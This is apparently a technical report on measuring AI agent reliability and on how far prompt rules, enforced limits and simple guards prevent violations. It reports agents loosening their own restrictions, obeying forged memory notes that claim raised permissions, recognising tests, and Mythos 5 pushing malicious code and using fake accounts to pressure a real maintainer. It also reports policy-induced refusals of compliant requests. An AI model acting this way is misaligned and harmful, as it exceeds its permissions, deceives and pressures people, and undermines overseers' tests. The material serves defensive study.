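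A developer's track record rarely provides that much. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. The formula also applies only if the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good track record with a long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically.

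Prior evidence can add more confidence when it gives reason to believe that a program has no dangerous faults at all, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. Littlewood and Strigini came to emphasise this "probability of perfection" in 2011. Suppose an owner is 90% sure that a program cannot cause a large wrongful payment, and it then handles a million payments without one. The chance that it will handle another million cleanly is at least 97%, however often it would fail if it did have a fault. With no prior opinion, the chance would be 50%. A short program that enforces a payment cap, unlike a language model, might justify such confidence, because a reviewer can check every line.

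Owners may also choose a prior that gives the answer they want. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) guard against this by calculating the result for a range of priors and reporting the range of answers. If a deployment looks acceptable only at the favourable end, the case for it depends on an opinion about which prior to use. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and they note that agents that use tools or keep a memory need a different method.

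Knowing where failures can happen often saves more testing than a general prior does. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and software outside the model sends all other payments only to accounts that a clerk has verified. If large wrongful payments can happen only in the first group, roughly 180 payments a year are at risk. One failure in ten years is then one in 1,825 of these payments, so about 5,500 clean trials of this kind can replace 5.5 million ordinary ones. This saving depends entirely on the software keeping all other payments to verified accounts.

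### Where agents break the assumptions

A system's error rate can change when its work changes. Software engineers call the mix of tasks, inputs and conditions that a system meets in use its operating profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates its effect with an example from the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who took 90% of their questions from the first test and the rest from the second would see about 13% wrong answers, while a user with an even mix would see about 27%.

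A small change in the mix of payments could make the payments agent exceed its tolerance of 50 wrongful payments a year. Suppose it mishandles a fifth of the payments that follow a change of bank details and no others. If one payment in 1,000 follows such a change, the agent makes about 37 wrongful payments a year. If the company takes over a competitor and the share rises to one in 100, the agent makes 365.

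Differences in wording also affect results. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. A test that uses only one invoice template would miss such an effect.

If each step of a task had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a task of 100 steps would succeed about 90% of the time and one of 1,000 steps about 37%. Real steps depend on one another, so owners have to measure long tasks directly. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more, while the score on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A coding agent's results on short tasks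 are therefore poor evidence of how it will do on long ones, though a document assistant's may be better evidence.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs to study how errors spread in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Half of the original errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

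In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Those turns all followed from the same mistake, so the whole task should count as one trial rather than 81.

**Attackers choose the inputs.** Tests on a random sample provide little evidence of how an agent will handle someone who searches for exceptions. If each new wording of a fraudulent invoice has a one in 1,000 chance of deceiving the agent, an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and may be able to use it repeatedly. The failure rate on ordinary invoices doesn't measure this risk, so Zhao treats security as a separate claim that needs its own threat analysis. The payments agent's 11,000 trials can support a claim about honest mistakes,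 but a claim about fraud needs tests by skilled people who are trying to commit it.

**Graders make mistakes.** A grader is the person or program that decides whether a trial succeeded. If it detects only 80% of wrongful payments, the owner needs about 13,700 clean trials instead of 11,000. That correction works only if the grader misses failures at random. If it never checks the recipient's account number, no number of trials will reveal payments to the wrong account. False alarms become a problem in very large tests. A grader that wrongly flags one correct payment in 10,000 would produce about 550 false alarms in 5.5 million trials, and people would have to investigate them all to be sure none was a real failure.

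Published tests have serious marking errors too. τ-bench is a widely used benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests such as refunds and booking changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that 24 of its original 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key. The software that runs a test can also distort the results. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from another public collection, a content filter had stopped the main agent and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

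**The agent may recognise the test.** A capable model could recognise test data from invented company names, round sums or an empty payment history. If it then takes more care than it would in real use, the tests will understate its error rate. For example, if the payments agent recognises 90% of the test payments and makes no mistakes on those, only 1,100 of the 11,000 trials provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the bound rises from 50 wrongful payments a year to about 500. If it recognises every test, even 5.5 million clean trials provide no evidence about its normal behaviour.

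More tests of the same kind cannot correct this. An owner can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better approach is to make the test hard to distinguish from real work, for example by giving the agent copies of recent invoices and replacing the payment service with software that only records what the agent tries to send. The owner can then compare how often the agent asks for help or rejects an invoice in the test with how often it does so in its first weeks of supervised work. A large difference would be reason to distrust the test, though a small one would not prove that the agent behaves the same way in rare, dangerous cases.

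### How researchers measure agent reliability

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. To measure reliability, researchers also use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Khanal and colleagues cite results for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt but only 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. The agent must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, so an owner could learn a lot by finding out which tasks it handles reliably.

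This is also why repeating a test adds less evidence than it seems to. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and q measures the average random variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts at each task reduce only the q term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was. For the payments agent, running 110 invoices 100 times each gives 11,000 trials but still tests only 110 invoices. Even if no run fails, the agent could fail on up to 2.7% of other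 invoices.

Milletarì and Kundu also warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt succeeds. A report might therefore list an agent that passes 20 out of 20 attempts as 100% reliable, with a margin of error of zero. The exact version of the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as 14%.

They applied their method to a fairly small open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training on business tasks. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but of the 104 tasks, the success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28. Some of those changes were random, since each task had a limited number of attempts. Still, an owner who looked only at the average could approve an update that makes the agent worse at the task that matters most.

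Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability has four dimensions, which they break down into twelve measures:

| Dimension | What it means | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets similar results each time | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | It copes with changes in conditions | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail |
| Predictability | Its confidence matches its results | Ask how confident it is after each task |
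| Safety | It rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Have a language model look for violations and rate their severity |

One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Over those two years, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, despite large gains in accuracy. Even the newest models often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

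The safety results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the failure that matters most for a payments agent.

A high score can be misleading. The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that always fails a task scores as well as one that always completes it. The safety score depends on the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a major violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging could hide rare disasters. They also recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act without human review.

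An owner can use these measures to compare models and find weaknesses, but the tests are too small to justify letting an agent make payments on its own. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of the 26 airline tasks, its true violation rate on similar tasks could be as high as 11%. The payments agent with an enforced cap needs a rate about 400 times lower.

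## How well prompt-based safeguards work when measured

To measure the effect of a rule in a prompt, researchers give an agent the same tasks with and without the rule and count how often the agent does what the rule forbids. In tests published in 2026, rules usually prevented most violations but seldom all. Their effect varied widely between models and also depended on how people worded their requests and what other text was in the model's input.

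### How a rule differs from a permission

When an agent asks a server to delete a volume, the server checks whether the agent's credential allows it. The agent's reason for asking doesn't affect the result. A rule in a prompt involves no such check. The model receives the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's stored notes and the output of its tools as a single sequence of text, and produces its next action from all of it. The rule makes a forbidden action less likely, but a task that seems to need the action, or any other text in favour of it, makes it more likely.

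Some of the text an agent reads may come from an attacker. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, observes that a model cannot verify from a stored note alone whether the authority claimed in the note is genuine. In one of Leong's tests, the system prompt gave three OpenAI models read-only access, and the user asked for a deletion anyway. The models attempted no deletions in 150 trials, and they also attempted none when a note in memory gave a business reason for the deletion. But when the note claimed that their permissions had been temporarily raised, they called the deletion tool in 53 of 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini did so in all 50 of its trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

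A rule in the prompt also cannot keep information from the model that has to apply it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied agents that handle data companies share under contract. When only the prompt stated the duty to protect certain fields, those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. A better model would not have helped, because the data arrives before the model can act on the rule. In the documents assistant, a rule about salaries could at most stop the agent from repeating a figure it had already read. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, therefore recommend filtering search results by the user's permissions before the model sees them, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

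### Forbidden tools and forbidden amounts

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether models keep to a list of permitted tools. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its area of work. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The agent could see 71 to 182 tools, only some of them permitted. The test compared agents given no guidance with agents whose system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others.

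Without the rule, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. (The paper's abstract gives this range for models under explicit instructions, but its results show that the range comes from the runs without them.) The rule cut the rate from 66.0% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.5% to 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 48.5% to 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models' general ability would not have predicted this order, since the rule worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, than on Haiku 4.5, a more capable commercial one.

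The rule's effect also depended on the type of request. Claims of rank, like the supposed finance chief's, succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 96% of tasks without the rule and 22% with it. The success rate of requests that began with a harmless step and then asked for a forbidden one fell from 38% to zero. Requests that only implied the forbidden action succeeded against Qwen slightly more often with the rule (58%) than without it (52%), though a difference of three tasks in 50 is probably chance.

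Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time, which probably made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use. In a further test, the models did not have to call a tool, and 100 requests were impossible to satisfy with the permitted tools. With the rule in its prompt, Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. A Haiku agent that can decline to call a tool may therefore break the rule much less often than 11.5% of the time. Uppala also tested only one wording of the rule.

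A list of permitted tools does not stop an agent from misusing a tool on the list. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about how an agent may use its permitted tools, such as a $500 limit on transfers, a ban on operations at certain hours or a requirement for two approvals. One Claude model wrote requests designed to produce a violation, and another, Claude Sonnet 5, acted on them in simulated workplaces backed by real databases. The researchers ran each action and inspected the result rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

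Shang and colleagues built their test from cases in which an agent that had not been given the policy violated it, so violation rates without the policy are close to 100% by design. Sonnet 5 broke the policy in 98.5% of 535 such cases when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. In 152 cases from other groups of scenarios, the rate fell from 99.3% to 13.2%. Stating the policy therefore prevents about 85% of the violations the agent would otherwise commit.

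The policy also led Sonnet 5 to refuse about 9% of the requests that complied with it, compared with none without the policy. At that rate the payments agent would refuse 45 of its 500 daily payments, although ordinary invoices would probably cause fewer refusals, since the test requests all involved restricted operations. An owner who gets many complaints about refusals is likely to weaken the policy. By contrast, all three models completed slightly more legitimate tasks with Uppala's list of tools than without it, perhaps because the list narrowed their choice of tools.

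### Requests in other words

An agent built on a system called Dispach was asked to create a file in its user's home directory. It had no permission to write there, so it added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and then wrote the file. This incident led Hossain and Mahmud to measure how often agents loosen their own restrictions and whether a rule in the prompt prevents it (*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, 2026).

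Six of the twelve test requests named a protected setting and asked the agent to change it. The other six only described a goal. In one of these, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The shortest way was to change the address on which the agent listens, which would also let other machines on the network connect. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and each request ran six times, or three times for the combined rule. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent saved a forbidden change.

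| Rule in the prompt | Requests that named the setting | Requests that described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Lists the forbidden settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Describes the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Does both | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Each rule stopped the requests that resembled its wording and had no measurable effect on the rest. When the rule listed the settings by name, a request about a password manager still led to a forbidden change in all six runs. The combined rule did better, but the agent still made a forbidden change in 4 of 36 runs, compared with 12 of 36 runs in the same batch without a rule.

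PocketOS's rule, which named only git commands, had the same weakness as the list of settings. Anyone who tests a rule with requests that reuse its wording will probably overrate it, so Hossain and Mahmud recommend writing the test requests in different words. A colleague who has never seen the rule could write them well.

The samples are small. Six runs of the same request are far from independent, and Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample for each kind of request nearer to six than to 36. If each of the six wordings counts as a single observation, zero failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on other wordings. Every request also gave the agent permission to change its settings, so the agent had to choose between its user and its standing instructions. Some owners would want the agent to follow the user in that conflict, but not when the settings control who can reach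 the agent.

### Evidence in favour of prompts

Leong found the lowest violation rate, 1.76%. Leong had GPT-5.1 write 50 messages that falsely claimed authority for deleting a directory, then planted each message in the memory of 15 models whose system prompt gave them read-only access and prohibited deletion. The models called the deletion tool 132 times in 7,500 trials, and 12 of the 15 never called it.

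However, hardly any of the models had a deletion rate close to the average. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions, which occurred in 24% of its trials. It ignored 29 of the 50 messages every time and obeyed 12 of them in at least half of their trials. For an owner who uses that model, 24% is a better estimate of the risk than the average.

The figures come from a corrected version that Leong published in October 2026, which withdraws the first version's claim that models often recognise a forged instruction and obey it anyway. The keyword search behind that claim had mostly matched sentences in which a model said it saw no sign of forgery. In the corrected version, Leong also gives several reasons for caution about the 1.76%:

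- **No matching runs without the rule.** The 1.76% does not show how many deletions the rule prevented. In a separate experiment with a permissive prompt, different messages and 29 models, the average rate was 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on whether Leong counted only calls that named the protected directory, also calls that would have deleted a folder containing it, or every deletion.
- **The layout of the conversation.** In a later test with the same 50 messages, Leong changed how the software presented them, including whether the conversation ended with a tool's output or a message from the user. The second layout raised the rate from 19.2% to 54.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and lowered it from 28.8% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1-mini.
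- **Zeros that mean nothing.** Under the first layout, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed none of the forged messages, but it also carried out none of 50 deletions that it was authorised to make. Its zero is no evidence that it respects the rule.
- **Failed calls.** All 500 original trials of GPT-5.5 had ended in technical errors, which the software recorded as good behaviour. A repeat in October produced 500 valid trials and no deletions.

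A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the rule. Leong tested o4-mini with one fixed attack message under a permissive prompt and a restrictive one, running 200 trials of each. The model deleted the directory in 96% of trials under the permissive prompt and 40.5% under the restrictive one, so the restrictive prompt prevented more than half of the deletions. With newly written attack messages, o4-mini made no deletions under either prompt. The choice of attack therefore mattered more than the rule, though the user's request also differed between the two set-ups.

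An instruction to examine a suspicious message before acting may work better than a prohibition. Leong gave ten models a forged note, with and without an instruction to analyse it first. The instruction cut deletions from 950 in 1,499 trials to 182 in 1,500. With the instruction, seven models made no deletions, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had deleted the directory nearly every time without it. GPT-4.1-mini made 150 of the 182 deletions. Among the other nine models, the rate fell from 59% to 2.4%.

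That result is impressive for a few sentences of text, but every trial used the same forged note. The exact wording of the instruction also matters. In another run with different notes, GPT-4.1-mini made 6 deletions in 150 trials when the instruction told it to report its findings, and 150 deletions when a longer version ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

OpenAI reports the strongest finding in favour of prompts. After its test agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation of how often a model working on hacking problems compromises systems outside its task. The rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a released product's system prompt and harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, assembles its prompts and carries out its calls).

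The prompt and the harness changed together, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the reduction came from the prompt. The harness may have removed opportunities to misbehave as well as discouraging the model from taking them. The baseline used a lighter, generic system prompt rather than none, so the full effect of having a prompt could be larger. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also gives no counts, which matter because a fall from 20% to 0.2% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but confirming the first takes about 1,500 runs without misbehavior and confirming the second takes about 30,000.

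Even so, the finding deserves weight because it concerns a complete production set-up and a kind of harm that had really occurred, whereas most experiments test a short rule written by a researcher. It suggests that results from bare models can greatly overstate how often a finished product misbehaves.

### The British replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026, during a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to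 accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, then telling it the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools:

1. They stopped the record of the original run just before the model submitted its malicious code.
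2. They produced the kind of summary that long-running agents receive of their own earlier work, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels from no clarifications to 16.

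The clarifications did not change the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 in place. But when the researchers asked it about the attack separately, with about four clarifications it said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Correct answers about a rule are therefore poor evidence that a model will follow the rule during a long task.

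Adding an explicit prohibition worked much better than giving the facts alone. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might have more effect.

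Part of the explanation may be how the model treated the evidence. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real developers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but could not confirm this without access to the training data.

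This suggests that conditional rules are especially weak. An infrastructure agent told not to delete "production" databases still has to decide which databases are production, and it may choose the answer that lets it finish its task. A rule against deleting any database leaves less room for this, but it also prevents some useful work.

The replay is an extreme case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, and Mythos 5 had already begun its attack when each replay started. Other models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. In a separate set of 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that their conduct was being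 tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

### A comparison with SIL 1

The violation rate without a rule divided by the rate with it is roughly equivalent to the risk reduction factor in IEC 61508. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 requires a factor of at least 10, so a rule would have to prevent at least nine in ten violations to meet it.

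| Test | Rate without the rule | Rate with the rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala, Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 1.3 |
| Leong, o4-mini, one fixed attack | 96% | 40.5% | 2.4 |
| Hossain and Mahmud, combined rule | 33% | 11% | 3.0 |
| Uppala, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 6.0 |
| Shang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.5% | 14.8% | 6.7 |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, explicit prohibition | 100% | 12% | 8.3 |
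| Uppala, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 16.5 |
| OpenAI, system prompt and harness together | Not published | Not published | Over 100 |

Only one result for a rule alone reaches a factor of 10, and given the uncertainty in its 4.0% figure, the true factor could be anywhere from about 9 to 37. OpenAI's figure would correspond to SIL 2, but it reflects the effect of the harness as well as the prompt. Leong's instruction to first analyse a message achieved a factor of about 5 averaged across all ten models, and 25 with GPT-4.1-mini excluded.

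The comparison is only an analogy, mainly because researchers designed these tests to provoke failures. A risk reduction factor in IEC 61508 applies to the demands a safeguard will meet in service, and it changes with the mix of demands. For Haiku 4.5, the same list of tools reduced violations by a factor of 4.4 in tests with claims of rank and prevented all of them in the two-step requests. Ordinary users rarely forge instructions, so a rule may do better in daily work than in these tests, as it did when Leong's three models turned down 150 plain requests for a deletion. It may do worse against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.

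As with the filter for fraudulent invoices, the remaining harm also depends on how often the safeguard is needed. Suppose that, without a rule, the infrastructure agent would wrongly delete something in one in 1,000 of its 7,300 yearly changes, or about seven times a year. A rule that reduced these deletions by a factor of 6.7 would leave about one a year, and a rule that reduced them by a factor of 100 would leave about one every 14 years. The weaker rule is good enough if each deletion takes an hour to fix, but neither rule is good enough if a single deletion could destroy the customer database.

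SIL 1 also requires evidence about how the safeguard was developed, and a prompt rule seldom has any. Someone can write or change a rule in a minute, and the model that follows it may change without the owner doing anything. A measured factor above 10 would therefore not be enough to make a prompt rule a SIL 1 safeguard.

Owners can still measure the factor by which a rule reduces their own agent's violations, and this takes fairly few trials when violations are common without the rule. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of test tasks when it has not been given the rule, a factor of 10 means a rate of 2%, which takes about 150 trials without a violation to confirm. If the agent hardly ever does the forbidden thing even without the rule, a test with no violations shows that the agent behaves well on those tasks, but the rule may have contributed nothing.

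## Limits enforced outside the model and the evidence they need

Rules in prompts rarely cut violations by more than a factor of ten, and a new model or a new wording can change the result. A limit enforced outside the model can be much more dependable, because it can be simple enough for people to check completely. For the same reason, when a system is too complex to check, nuclear and aviation engineers have long added a small guard that does nothing except prevent the worst outcomes.

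### A simple guard for a complex system

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out how much protection such a pair provides.

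Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most

p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because the simple system either has a fault or it doesn't, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next or depend on whether the complex system fails. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems would be wrong because they tend to fail on the same demands.

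Suppose the payments agent would try to pay an unapproved account 50 times a year, and its owner is 99.9% sure that the program enforcing the list of approved payees has no fault. The expected number of wrongful payments is then at most 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Probably none will ever get through, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program has a fault, in which case as many as 50 a year might.

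If an attacker can make the agent attempt a bad payment at will, p_A rises to 1 and the bound becomes p_B, so all the protection comes from the guard.

The complex system and its guard need different evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing enough to show that the complex system's failure probability is as low as about 10⁻⁴. For the guard, they want a precise statement of what it must prevent, a proof or thorough analysis showing that it does so, and tests with no failures. A single failure would disprove the claim that the guard is perfect, and they would then replace it. Aircraft guidelines similarly suggest that a function needing level A, the strictest level for airborne software, can be built from a level C main system and a level A monitor.

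The guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industry, describes a design called Simplex, in which an advanced controller runs only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. For most agents the fallback is to refuse the action, which is usually safe. A late payment, for example, does little harm. But stopping an infrastructure agent halfway through moving a database could leave customers without service, so its guard has to check the whole plan before the first step or have a tested way to undo the steps already taken.

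### When the argument holds

The guard has to be much simpler than the agent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping AI out of guards where possible, because guards need more assurance than the AI component they watch, and AI may make their behaviour impossible to verify. The report applies this to a vehicle whose sensor uses machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that the checks on systems built around a language model will often need more AI, although ordinary software can check some of the results. For example, a short program can check whether an account number is on a list but not whether an invoice is honest.

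Every dangerous action must also pass through the guard, and the agent must not be able to alter the guard. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions, treats the model, its memory and everything it reads as potentially hostile. It still assumes that the guard itself, the people who write its policy, the cryptographic keys and the machine it runs on can be trusted. A coding agent with administrator rights on that machine would undermine this assumption. AARM treats tools as only partly trusted, because a refund tool with a bug may pay more than the guard approved.

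The agent and the guard may also share a weakness. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault that affects both systems, so the bound becomes C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value of C for systems like the one at Sizewell. C will probably be much higher for an office system. For example, if the agent and its guard read suppliers' bank details from the same record, a fraudster who changes that record defeats both. If C is one in 1,000, the bound cannot fall below one in 1,000, however reliable the guard is in other respects.

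A guard can work exactly as specified and still enforce the wrong rule. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Similarly, a guard that blocks every command containing the word "delete" still allows a command that overwrites a file.

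Simple checks can produce many false alarms, which also cause problems, but they can also help an agent complete more tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four short programs, called gates, on a GPT-4o mini agent that handled airline bookings. The agent's tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong with no error message. The gates compared each proposed change with the policy and the booking records. They raised the share of successful tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

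One gate, which blocked forbidden cancellations, was right all 161 times it intervened. Another was right only 5% of the time, so an owner has to measure each gate separately. By design, all four gates let a request through if they crashed. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures completed tasks, but a guard against severe harm should block the request.

### The main limits

| Limit | What it guarantees | What can defeat it | Evidence that suits it |
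|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The service refuses requests outside the credential's scope or after it expires | Another credential within reach, or permission to create one | Configuration review, then an attempt at every forbidden operation |
| Filtered tool list | The agent cannot call a tool that software has removed | A general tool, such as a shell, that can do the same job | Inventory of the running system and direct calls to the removed tools |
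| Sandbox | Programs can use only the listed files and network addresses | Flaws in the sandbox software, shared folders | Penetration test |
| Spending cap and approved payees | Payments stay below a total and go only to listed accounts | Simultaneous payments, or a payee list the agent can edit | Exhaustive or formal checking |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data survives for a fixed time | Nobody notices in time, or the agent overwrites the data instead | Trial deletion and recovery |
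| Separate backups | A copy survives whatever the agent does to the live system | A shared administrator account, or damage older than the oldest copy | Restore drill |
| Human approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Fatigue, deception, missing information | Planted bad requests |

**Credentials** are often the easiest limit to check because there are few combinations to test. If a hosting service offers 40 operations and the company has three environments, a script can try all 120 combinations on disposable resources, using the agent's own credential, and confirm that only the intended ones succeed. The owner then doesn't need thousands of random trials. Giving the credential a short lifetime mainly protects against theft. It would not have prevented PocketOS's data loss, which took nine seconds, unless the token had already expired.

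*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stricter options. Some systems let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, and some agents have a "logged out" mode in which they work without the user's credentials.

**Tool lists** are most useful when they prevent a dangerous combination. The Forum reports that practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out. Removing any one blocks that route. The documents assistant has access to private data and may read untrusted documents, so its owner should be very reluctant to give it email.

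**Sandboxes** can't plausibly be perfect, because they usually depend on a large operating system. The best evidence is a penetration test, in which skilled people try to break out. If they fail, that shows only that those testers could not break out in the time they had. A more capable model might still succeed, so the test should include attacks by a model at least as strong as the agent. The owner should repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available.

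Even a simple **spending cap** can fail when payments arrive at the same time. Suppose the payments agent has spent $740,000 of a $750,000 daily cap and sends 100 payments of $10,000 at once. If the program that enforces the cap checks each payment against the same running total, it approves them all, and the agent exceeds the cap by $990,000. Tests that send one payment at a time would miss this error, but it would be found by a model checker, a program that explores every order in which the steps can happen. With a program this small, engineers may also be able to prove that the total never exceeds the cap.

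Such proofs are not yet routine for agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among areas needing progress, and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services.

**Delayed deletion** helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends, so the delay has to be longer than the longest period in which nobody is looking. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The agent's credential also must not be able to shorten the delay. The owner can test both requirements by deleting a dummy volume with that credential and trying to make the deletion permanent.

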